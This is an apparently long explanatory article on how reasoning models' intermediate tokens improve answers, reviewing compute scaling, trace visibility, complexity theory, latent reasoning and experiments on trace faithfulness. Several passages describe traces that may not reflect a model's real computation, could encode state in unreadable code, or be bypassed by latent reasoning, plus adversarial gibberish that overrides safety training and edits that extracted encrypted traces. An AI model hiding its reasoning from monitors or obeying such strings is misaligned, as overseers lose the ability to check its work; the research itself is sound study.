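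A vote helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 per cent of its attempts and makes the same mistake in the rest. A vote among five attempts will be right about 68 per cent of the time. If the model is right in only 40 per cent of attempts, the vote lowers that to about 32 per cent. A perfect verifier would find a correct answer among those same five attempts about 92 per cent of the time.

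This is why the method of choosing an answer matters. For o1, OpenAI reported 74 per cent on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 78.2 per cent with one attempt to 84.8 per cent with 256 attempts and a scoring model. These gains are expensive. At the Opus price above, 64 traces of 8,000 tokens with their answers would cost about $10.50, and 1,000 would cost $164.

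Separate attempts can run at the same time, so five take about as long as one, while a trace five times as long takes about five times as long to write. An early mistake in one attempt also doesn't carry over to the others. But one attempt can't build on another's results the way later steps in a longer trace can build on earlier ones. Voting also works only when answers can match exactly, as with numbers but not essays.

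The advantage that Yue and colleagues' base models had when given hundreds of attempts helps a user only if something can pick out the right answer. That is often possible for code with good tests, but usually not for a medical question with no answer key.

OpenAI sells extra computation as a "pro" mode, which developers can combine with any effort level the model supports. The company charges for the tokens and says this mode performs "more model work", but does not explain whether the model produces longer traces, more traces or both.

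### When extra tokens are wasted or harmful

Companies advise against using the highest setting for everything. Google says a question like "Where was DeepMind founded?" needs no thinking, and OpenAI recommends "xhigh" only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

It is hard to tell from ordinary use whether long traces make models less accurate, because models tend to write more on hard questions and also get more of those wrong. Long traces would therefore be associated with wrong answers even if every extra token helped. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to vary it while keeping the questions the same.

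One way to shorten traces is to block words that often start a detour. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from generating words such as "wait" and "hmm". They tested five families of R1-style models on ten benchmarks. The maximum reduction in trace length was between 27 and 51 per cent, depending on the family, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, so many of the passages that began with such words had been unnecessary.

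This is compatible with *s1*, where adding "Wait" helped. Muennighoff and colleagues added the word only when the model was about to stop, which gave it another chance to find a mistake. Wang, Feng and colleagues removed it everywhere, including places where the model had nothing to correct, and their models could still check their work in other words. The two results suggest that some rechecking is useful but much of it is unnecessary, and that the presence of "Wait" doesn't reliably show which rechecking is useful.

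Longer traces can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes easy questions with a distracting detail added. In one, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61 per cent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model must work out how many fruits you have. The answer is two. The Claude models in the study became more likely to use the irrelevant detail in their calculations as their traces grew longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better, but were more likely to apply a familiar solution to a question that only resembled a well-known problem.

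The researchers built these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how often longer traces do harm in normal use, and the models date from 2025. But the results do show that more intermediate text can make answers worse. Anything the model writes, including a bad idea, becomes input for later passes.

### Who can read the trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token it generates, edit the trace, and let the model continue from the altered text. DeepSeek also returns the trace through its own API, in a field separate from the answer.

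Closed models, by contrast, have come to show less of their thinking. Anthropic's *extended thinking* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. The newest models omit even the summary by default, and no setting returns the raw trace. Some may refuse if a user asks them to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

A different model writes Anthropic's summaries of the trace, and the model that answered never receives them. A mistake in a summary therefore can't have affected the answer, and a sensible summary doesn't prove that the trace was sensible. OpenAI's documentation includes a summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" Several sentences of it are about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." Readers can't tell from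 the summary how much of that deliberation was in the trace.

The same gap exists in published research. OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's trace for its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check the proof without the trace, but anyone who wants to know how the model found it, including how many approaches failed first, has only the summary.

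OpenAI has given several reasons for withholding traces. When it launched o1 in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour. To keep the trace informative, OpenAI wanted to avoid training the model on how to behave in it, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* later gave "safety" as the reason for showing only summaries.

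Anthropic's main stated reason is to prevent distillation by other developers. Its *Preserved thinking* describes large campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's reasoning. Encryption alone did not stop this, because users could edit the earlier conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print its trace. For Anthropic's newest models, the API checks that the text before a trace is unchanged. Anthropic argues that a copied model could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks, and adds that traces can contain private information.

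The worry about copying is well founded, since DeepSeek's small models gained so much from R1's traces. A company would also have a commercial reason to protect its traces, even if no copied model were dangerous. Whatever the motive, outside researchers can study full traces in open models, but for most leading closed models they have to rely on summaries or on what the company chooses to publish.

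## Why does writing more tokens make the answer better?

The basic explanation, from the first section, is that later passes can build on results written in earlier ones. Theory and experiments on small models support this explanation for problems whose steps depend on one another. It is less clear how much of the gain this explains on everyday questions, where the extra text may also help in other ways.

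### How much fits into one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which every layer computes new activations for every token in the context window. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token use activations from the tokens before it. The hardware can process all the tokens in a layer at once, but it must process the layers in order because each layer uses the output of the one below. A network with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of calculation in sequence, regardless of the question's length. A longer question only adds more calculations to each round.

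Some long problems need very few rounds. Suppose a coin starts heads up and you get a list of 500 instructions, each of which is "turn" or "leave". The order makes no difference, so you only have to count the turns. If the total is odd, the coin ends up showing tails.

With cups, the order matters. Five cups stand in a row, ABCDE, and someone makes three swaps:

1. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE.
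2. Swapping positions 2 and 4 gives BDCAE.
3. Swapping positions 1 and 5 gives EDCAB.

A model that writes out each arrangement can produce the next one from just the latest arrangement and the next swap. Both are in the context window, where the model can retrieve them through attention. The three-hundredth swap is no harder than the third, because the model only has to apply one swap at a time.

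The software also saves activations from earlier passes for later passes to use, but the output of layer 20 at one token can affect only layers 21 and above at later tokens. A written token enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can process it.

A model that has to name the final arrangement immediately could still work it out by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 swaps take ten. But a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of rounds, so any given network will be unable to handle a long enough list.

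### What the theorems say

To make this precise, computer scientists compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn a few 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, which corresponds to the number of rounds. They sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them as the input gets longer. In the first three classes below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square.

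- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. These make it possible to count, so the coin problem is in TC⁰.
- NC¹ allows only gates with one or two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. The cup problem is in NC¹, because the number of rounds of pairing grows in the same way.
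- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class includes the ones before it. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate tokens changes what a transformer can compute. It builds on their earlier finding that a transformer without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰.

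| Intermediate tokens | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² | About 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to another each time it reads a symbol. The cup game works this way, and its states are the 120 possible arrangements. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, a single pass can't solve the game for swap lists of every length, but a model that writes about one token per swap can.

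For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the most recent token that recorded a change there, so it never needs a full copy of the tape.

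*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. A transformer writing T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In the paper's construction, each pass looks up the two inputs to one gate, computes the gate's output and writes it as a token, which resets the depth of that result to zero.

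Their model of a transformer is stricter than Merrill and Sabharwal's because it stores every number with a fixed number of bits and rounds after each addition, as real hardware does. With these limits, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, so even the coin problem becomes too hard once the list is long enough. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

Li and colleagues also explain why a few tokens add so little. If a trace consists of ten tokens and each can be 0 or 1, only 1,024 traces are possible. A circuit could check all of them at once and keep the consistent one, without any extra depth. A trace of hundreds of tokens has too many possibilities for that.

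Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved comparable results for two kinds of school mathematics, working out arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they used arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. With the prime 7, a trace for one expression would be:

(2 + 3) × 4 − 1 = 5 × 4 − 1 = 6 − 1 = 5

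Each step does one operation and copies the rest of the expression. The arithmetic is modulo 7, so 5 × 4 gives 6, because 20 is 6 more than a multiple of 7. A transformer with five layers can write these steps for expressions of any length. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answer without the steps for expressions of every length, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. Feng and colleagues say the written steps increase the network's "effective depth", which grows with the length of the solution.

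### Small transformers trained with and without steps

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on four tasks, including a formal version of the cup game. The models received a series of rearrangements of five objects and had to work out the combined result. Without written steps, their accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five options. They solved the task well when they wrote out the steps, even with few layers.

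The models that wrote steps also had more information during training, since they learned from every intermediate result as well as the answer. To test whether this explained their success, Li and colleagues trained another group of models to predict the same intermediate results while reading the question, but without writing them down for later use. These models did better than those trained on answers alone, but still failed at the cup task. The extra information was therefore not enough, and the models that wrote steps succeeded because they could build on their written results.

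Another task was repeated squaring, again with numbers that wrap around at a prime. With the prime 11 and a starting value of 3, the results are 9, then 4 (from 81), then 5 (from 16). A mathematical shortcut exists when the number is prime, but the task was still hard for transformers to learn without written steps. A single-layer transformer could learn it when it wrote down each square. For comparison, the researchers included addition that wraps around at 7, which a network can do in parallel, like the coin problem. Shallow models could do this without written steps for lists of moderate length, although steps still helped on longer ones.

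Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60 per cent. Models trained on written solutions learned to solve the problems and could handle inputs longer than those in training. One of the programming problems was edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another. The usual method fills in a table in which each entry depends on earlier ones, and a model can write out that table in its trace.

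### What the theorems leave open

These results show what some transformer could do with the right weights, but not that training will find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply to anything a model could learn, but that their constructions don't imply a model will learn to use its steps well. They also assume a slightly modified network with an idealized form of attention. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, which would be impractical.

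The limits also apply only to inputs that are long enough. A network could handle a million swaps in 20 rounds by combining them in pairs, and large models have several times that many layers. So the theorem about cups can't explain why a large model might get ten swaps wrong. More likely, the model never learned the pairing method, because people usually write out such puzzles one move at a time, and that is the method in its training data.

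The apple problem from the beginning shows this even more clearly. Dozens of layers should be plenty for one subtraction and one addition, yet a model that had to answer immediately got it wrong. The written steps probably helped because they split an unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, 23 − 20 and 3 + 6. I think splitting questions this way matters as much as depth for many of the questions people ask, and the theorems don't cover it.

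The most powerful result is of little practical use, because a trace of n² tokens for a 10,000-token question would be 100 million tokens long.

The theorems also don't show that the text of a real trace contributes to the answer in the way it appears to. Feng and colleagues' proof uses ordinary mathematical notation, and they conclude that language models "have the potential to convey meaningful human thoughts". Their proof shows that readable steps can be enough to complete a long calculation, but Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions work just as well with tokens that no reader would recognize as steps.

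### Tokens as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, base a general account of intermediate tokens on this point. They ask you to imagine a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem by writing down partial results, but you would do some of the work in your head without recording it. You might also use abbreviations that only you understand, so someone else could easily misread the board.

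The formal version is short. Let S₀ be the user's input and M the model. Each pass adds one token to the sequence:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The symbol ⊕ means that the new token is added to the end. The next pass receives only the sequence Sₖ, so Sₖ holds the state of the computation, which is the information needed to continue. The stored activations don't change this, because the model could recompute them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues therefore find the word "scratchpad" misleading, since a person using a scratchpad also has a memory, while a language model's only memory from one pass to the next is the tokens.

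A state doesn't show how it came about. Many different series of swaps could put the cups in the order BDCAE, and the result of the next swap doesn't depend on which one did. A trace can therefore be essential to the answer even if a reader learns little from it about how the network produced each line.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes down each number needs all the earlier ones to compute 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how it did so, because the list doesn't include the formula. Another program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, which would leave gaps in the list.

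The program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every number looks wrong, but the program can still get 42 from the last one. Similarly, a model could in principle write "however" for BDCAE and "therefore" for EDCAB, and its trace would look like odd prose. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might stand for something other than reconsidering.

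This shows that models could write in code, but it isn't evidence that real models do. Levy and colleagues suggest that they may not, because models learn from a huge amount of text in which words have their ordinary meanings, and a private code would take extra computation to write and read. A model would more naturally store "3 apples left" in those words. The account is most useful as a warning that a trace can improve the answer without being a complete or literal description of the computation.

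### Dots instead of words

If tokens help by storing results, then tokens without content should be useless. Wei and colleagues tested this in their 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting by having a model write a row of dots, as many as the problem would have needed in real steps. The model did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this result. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer.

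Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that producing dots before answering can help a model under special conditions. They trained a small transformer of 34 million parameters on two artificial tasks. One was to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with sums that wrap around at 10. A list of 12 items contains 220 groups of three, and a network can check each group without knowing the result for any other. On the hardest version of this task, accuracy was 66 per cent when the model answered immediately and 100 per cent when it first produced a row of dots.

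In the other task, the model had to find pairs of items that add up to zero in a list disguised by a rule. The rule came only at the end, so the model could not find the pairs while it was still reading the list. It scored 79 per cent without intermediate tokens, 94 per cent with dots and 95 per cent with meaningful steps.

The models learned to use dots by training on a mixture of examples, some with dots and others with written steps that split the problem into independent checks. Training on steps that built on each other, as the steps people write usually do, didn't carry over to dots. Models trained on ordinary text would be unlikely to learn this skill by chance.

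Dots help because each one gives every layer another position at which to calculate. The network can check some groups of three at the first dot, others at the second, and combine the results at the end. The dots add parallel computation but no further sequential steps, so they would eventually fail on the cup game. But the experiment shows that intermediate tokens can improve an answer without storing a result in the text. The computation happens in the activations, so anyone reading the trace would see only a row of dots.

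### Latent reasoning

A model can also send a result back to its first layer without turning it into words. In latent reasoning, it carries out several steps in its activations.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) developed a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. During the reasoning phase, the software feeds the network's final activations from each pass directly into the next one instead of picking a token. The researchers first trained the model on written steps, then gradually replaced more of those steps with these activations.

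A set of activations can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 16 bits. The GPT-2 model used for Coconut passes on 768 numbers instead of a token. Hao and colleagues suggest that these numbers can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a model that writes out its steps has to choose one.

The results depended on the task. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a web of made-up categories, Coconut got 97.0 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for written steps. On the GSM8K word problems, it got 34.1 per cent right, about twice the 16.5 per cent for answering directly but below the 42.9 per cent for written steps.

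Recurrent-depth models take their extra steps inside a single pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Its middle layers form a block that can run as many times as the user chooses, with each run starting from the previous run's output. Running the block more times improved accuracy on reasoning tests, up to a point, without any additional text. The theorems about fixed depth don't apply to such a network if the number of repetitions can grow with the problem.

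In *Position* (2026), the latest version of their critique of the word "thinking", Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues cite Coconut and later work as some evidence that steps outside ordinary language can raise accuracy further. They argue that developers should be free to optimize intermediate tokens for correct answers alone, even if the tokens no longer look like language.

A model that uses latent reasoning could satisfy the functional claim from the first section but not the technical one. A recurrent-depth model, for example, might work through a problem in steps that really lead to its answer, yet write nothing before answering.

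### Kambhampati's alternative: the trace as an addition to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues offer a different way to think about why intermediate tokens help. Some additions to a prompt make a model more likely to answer correctly. A thinking model, on this view, has learned to generate useful additions for itself. They write the condition as an inequality:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

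T is the task as stated in the prompt, and PA is the "prompt augmentation", the text added to the prompt. LLM(x) is what the model writes in response to x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The inequality holds when the model is more likely to solve the task with the addition than without it. If the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time on its own and 70 per cent of the time with a certain trace, that trace is an effective augmentation. Training would then mean learning a function that produces a good augmentation for each task.

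On this account, the added text need not make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues compare it to the strings of gibberish that can get a model to ignore its safety training. Those strings contain no argument, but they change what the model is likely to write next. The researchers suggest, as a "speculative" direction for research, that intermediate tokens bring a problem "closer to its training distribution", that is, closer to the kind of text the model has learned to continue correctly.

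The idea fits the apple problem because "3 + 6 =" appears in training data far more often than a story about a cafeteria followed directly by the right total. It also fits the finding that "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy, even though the phrase contains no part of any solution.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The inequality holds whenever intermediate tokens help at all, so it can't be used to choose between Kambhampati's account and the stored-state account. A trace that stores the arrangement of the cups raises the probability of a correct answer, and so does a row of dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiment. Storing state is one way an augmentation could work, so the two accounts conflict only if Kambhampati's also includes the claim that the trace usually helps in some other way, for example by making the prompt look familiar.

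Editing the trace could test that claim. Suppose the model has written BDCAE after the second swap, and a researcher changes it to DBCAE before the model continues. If the trace stores the state, the final swap of positions 1 and 5 should now produce the wrong answer EBCAD instead of EDCAB. If the trace only makes the prompt more familiar, EBCAD should be no more likely than any other mistake. The test can still miss a stored state, since the model might detect the inconsistency and go back to the original list of swaps, or might keep the real state in a code that the edit didn't change.

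The two accounts also differ on which tasks should benefit. If tokens store state, they should help most on tasks with many dependent steps, and the model should need more of them as the number of steps grows. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that intermediate steps helped most on tasks like the cup game and less on addition. Familiarity alone doesn't predict that difference, because the researchers trained all the models from scratch on the same kinds of problems they later tested.

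On the other side, Kambhampati and colleagues trained a transformer on difficult mazes, with traces from a standard search program, and then gave it "mazes" with no walls, which a search program can solve in very few steps. The transformer often wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it filled its context window, and failed to solve them. The length of these traces did not reflect how much computation the problem required. But the traces may still have stored state, since a model can accurately keep track of a useless search.

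A third test would be to give the model a trace from a different problem of the same type. A trace about other swaps would look just as familiar but contain the wrong arrangements. If it helped as much as the correct trace, that would be strong evidence against stored state. Kambhampati's group trained models on traces that belonged to other problems and found that accuracy could stay as high as with correct ones. But those models learned to write the mismatched traces, so each might have learned its own way of using them. To find out whether a trained model depends on what its trace contains, researchers have to change the trace while the model is running.

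## Does it matter what the intermediate text says?

The answer depends on whether researchers change the traces a model learns from or edit a trace while the model is running. A model might have learned equally well from other traces and still depend on the one it has just written, just as traffic can keep left or right, but a driver who switches sides partway down the road will crash.

### Mazes and mismatched traces

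The best-known evidence that content matters little comes from changing the training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task where a program can check every line of a trace. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, and the model has to give a path from a start cell to a goal cell. The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

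f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the distance to the goal in rows and columns, ignoring walls. For a cell four steps from the start and three columns and two rows from the goal, f is 4 + 5 = 9. When A* adds this cell to its list, the trace gets a line such as "create 7 3 c4 c5", where 7 and 3 are the cell's coordinates. When A* explores the cell, the trace gets a similar line beginning with "close".

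The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw the correct search trace before each path. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with another maze's trace but its own correct path. One model saw only mazes and paths. The table shows the percentage of new mazes the models solved. The loop-free and long-corridor mazes have only one route between any two cells, while the caves and the mazes with randomly placed walls can have several.

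| Training mazes and traces | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces mostly did as well as the others or better, although they never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the random-wall training from different starting weights.

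These models can't have been storing the progress of their search in the text. Mazes and traces were paired at random, so the better a model learned to imitate the traces, the less its own traces had to do with the maze it was solving. Something else must explain why these models did better than models trained without traces. Extra tokens give the network more positions at which to calculate, as rows of dots can. The traces also contain many neighbouring cells and distances, which may teach a model how a grid works even when they describe the wrong maze.

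In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces. Accuracy dipped for the mixtures and recovered when every trace was swapped. The researchers conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. But the dip also suggests that the model trained on correct traces made some use of their content, since otherwise swapping a few of them should not have lowered accuracy.

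Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that right answers often follow invalid traces. When the model trained on correct loop-free traces solved a new loop-free maze, its trace was valid 97.7 per cent of the time. When the random-wall model solved a maze of its own kind, the figure was 81.1 per cent. They treat anything below 100 per cent as a sign that trace and answer are only loosely connected. That is a strict standard, because a single error makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid, even if it concerns a cell far from the path.

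On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell to 51.8 per cent. Trace length also stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar kinds of maze. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on new loop-free mazes but 0.02 on random-wall ones. In about 8 per cent of this model's responses across all kinds of maze, the trace followed the rules of A* to the end and found a path, but the model then gave a different one.

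Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between correct answers and valid traces. The researchers trained the models further with outcome rewards, using the group-relative method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces then solved 89.1 per cent of such mazes, up from 56.2 per cent, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent, as one would expect when the reward depended only on the final answer.

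### Wrong traces with right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes a similar experiment by the same laboratory on models already trained on English. It used questions about short texts. One text lists a man's employers with dates, and the question is who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the time relation, "during", and quotes the line about the museum. A wrong trace gives a different relation and quotes a different line, but is still followed by the right answer.

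After training on wrong traces, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote that the relation was "overlap" and that the relevant fact was a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in 1959. It then answered "History Museum of Armenia". Nothing in that trace leads to the museum, so the model must have found the answer in some other way.

The overall results are more mixed than this example. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions about overlapping dates (CoTemp QA), questions from real search queries (MARCO) and questions about short artificial stories (bAbI).

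| Model | Questions | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dates | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dates | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dates | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Search queries | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Search queries | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

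Training on wrong traces worked better than training on correct ones in three rows and worse in four. More importantly, training without any trace worked better than training on correct traces in five of the seven. These questions mostly need one lookup, which a model can do without writing anything, so they are a poor test of whether a trace's content matters. Traces produced a large gain only for Qwen on the search queries, where correct traces helped more than wrong ones. Models trained on wrong traces also often wrote the right fact in their own traces on the questions about dates. The researchers' scoring found it in 57 per cent of Qwen's traces and 74 per cent of the smaller Llama's.

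Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the traces that help a model are the ones people find easy to follow. They fine-tuned models on four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, and the short correct traces built by rule. They showed each kind to a separate group of 25 people, who rated on a five-point scale how well the text helped them understand why the model answered as it did. R1's traces scored 3.31 and the rule-built ones 4.86. Readers also found R1's traces much more demanding. Yet R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models, and the rule-built ones gave the lowest.

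This is good evidence against choosing training traces by how pleasant they are to read. It is weaker evidence about whether their meaning matters, because R1's traces are far longer than the rule-built ones, and a text can be tiring to read and still contain what the model needs.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite two results from other laboratories in support. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on traces for mathematics and coding problems. Many of the calculations in the traces were wrong, but the trained model still did much better than its base model. An earlier maze-solving system, Dualformer, improved after training on A* traces with steps missing. Both sets of damaged traces kept much of their original structure, so these results show that models can tolerate errors in their training traces, but not that any text would work.

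### Changing the numbers in a finished trace

None of this shows whether a finished model uses its trace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested that on eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They took a trace the model had written, altered the numbers in one step by small random amounts, added the words "The final result is" directly after that step, and measured how probable the model's original answer still was. They did this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those altered too. The score for a step is

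TTS = ½ (|a − b| + |c − d|)

Here a and b are the probabilities of the original answer with the step intact and with it altered, when the earlier steps are intact. The probabilities c and d are the same two when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose a is 0.90 and b is 0.88, so the step makes little difference when the earlier steps are intact. If c is 0.30 and d is 0.10, it makes more difference when they are altered. The step's score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11.

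The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that it makes almost no difference. On the MATH problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The statement that 30 to 60 per cent of steps have minimal causal impact is based on these figures. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. By contrast, 2.3 per cent of steps scored above 0.7 in traces from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, which means that altering the numbers in a single step could almost completely determine the answer.

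The method can give important steps low scores because the model has to answer immediately after the step in question. Early in a long solution it can't answer yet, whether or not the step is correct, so both probabilities are close to zero and so is the score. A step can therefore count as decorative even if all the later steps build on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. High scores can also be misleading, because a step that simply states the final number will get one.

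Zhao and colleagues then deleted steps and gave the models the remaining text. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. That quick loss is direct evidence that the model uses some of the text. The small effect of removing low-scoring steps is weaker evidence that those steps were useless, because once a trace contains a result, the model no longer needs the working that led to it.

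A further experiment deals with that objection. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 traces with half the steps removed, so that it learned to write shorter traces itself. On new MATH problems it still got 88 per cent right, using an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. That is a third fewer. The paper reports a reduction of 66 per cent, but that is the share that remained. So at least a third of the tokens had been unnecessary, even for producing the rest.

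Whether the model uses a written step also depends on its activations. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates high-scoring from low-scoring steps. They tested it on competition problems that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly despite an altered step. Pushing the activations for that step along this direction produced a wrong answer in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a push in a random direction. They could also get models to use a correct self-check that had previously had no effect on the answer, in about half of the cases at best.

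### Thought anchors

To get around the problem of forced answers, researchers can let the model carry on writing. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of R1 on ten hard MATH problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers had the model finish the problem 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it, where the model would usually write something else. They kept only the replacements with a different meaning and compared the final answers:

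importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move further apart. If the model gets the right answer in 80 of 100 runs with the sentence and 40 of 100 without it, and every wrong answer is the same, the sentence's importance is about 0.38. If the numbers are 80 and 78, it is about 0.001.

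Calculations ranked as the most important sentences when the model was forced to answer, but when it could continue, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about the work so far ranked highest. Bogdan and colleagues call such sentences "thought anchors". This is because once the model has chosen a method, the calculations more or less follow, and if one is missing, the model will probably write it anyway.

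One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first plans to count four binary digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits, so the answer is 19. A sentence that leads the model to recheck its plan can change the answer without containing any calculation.

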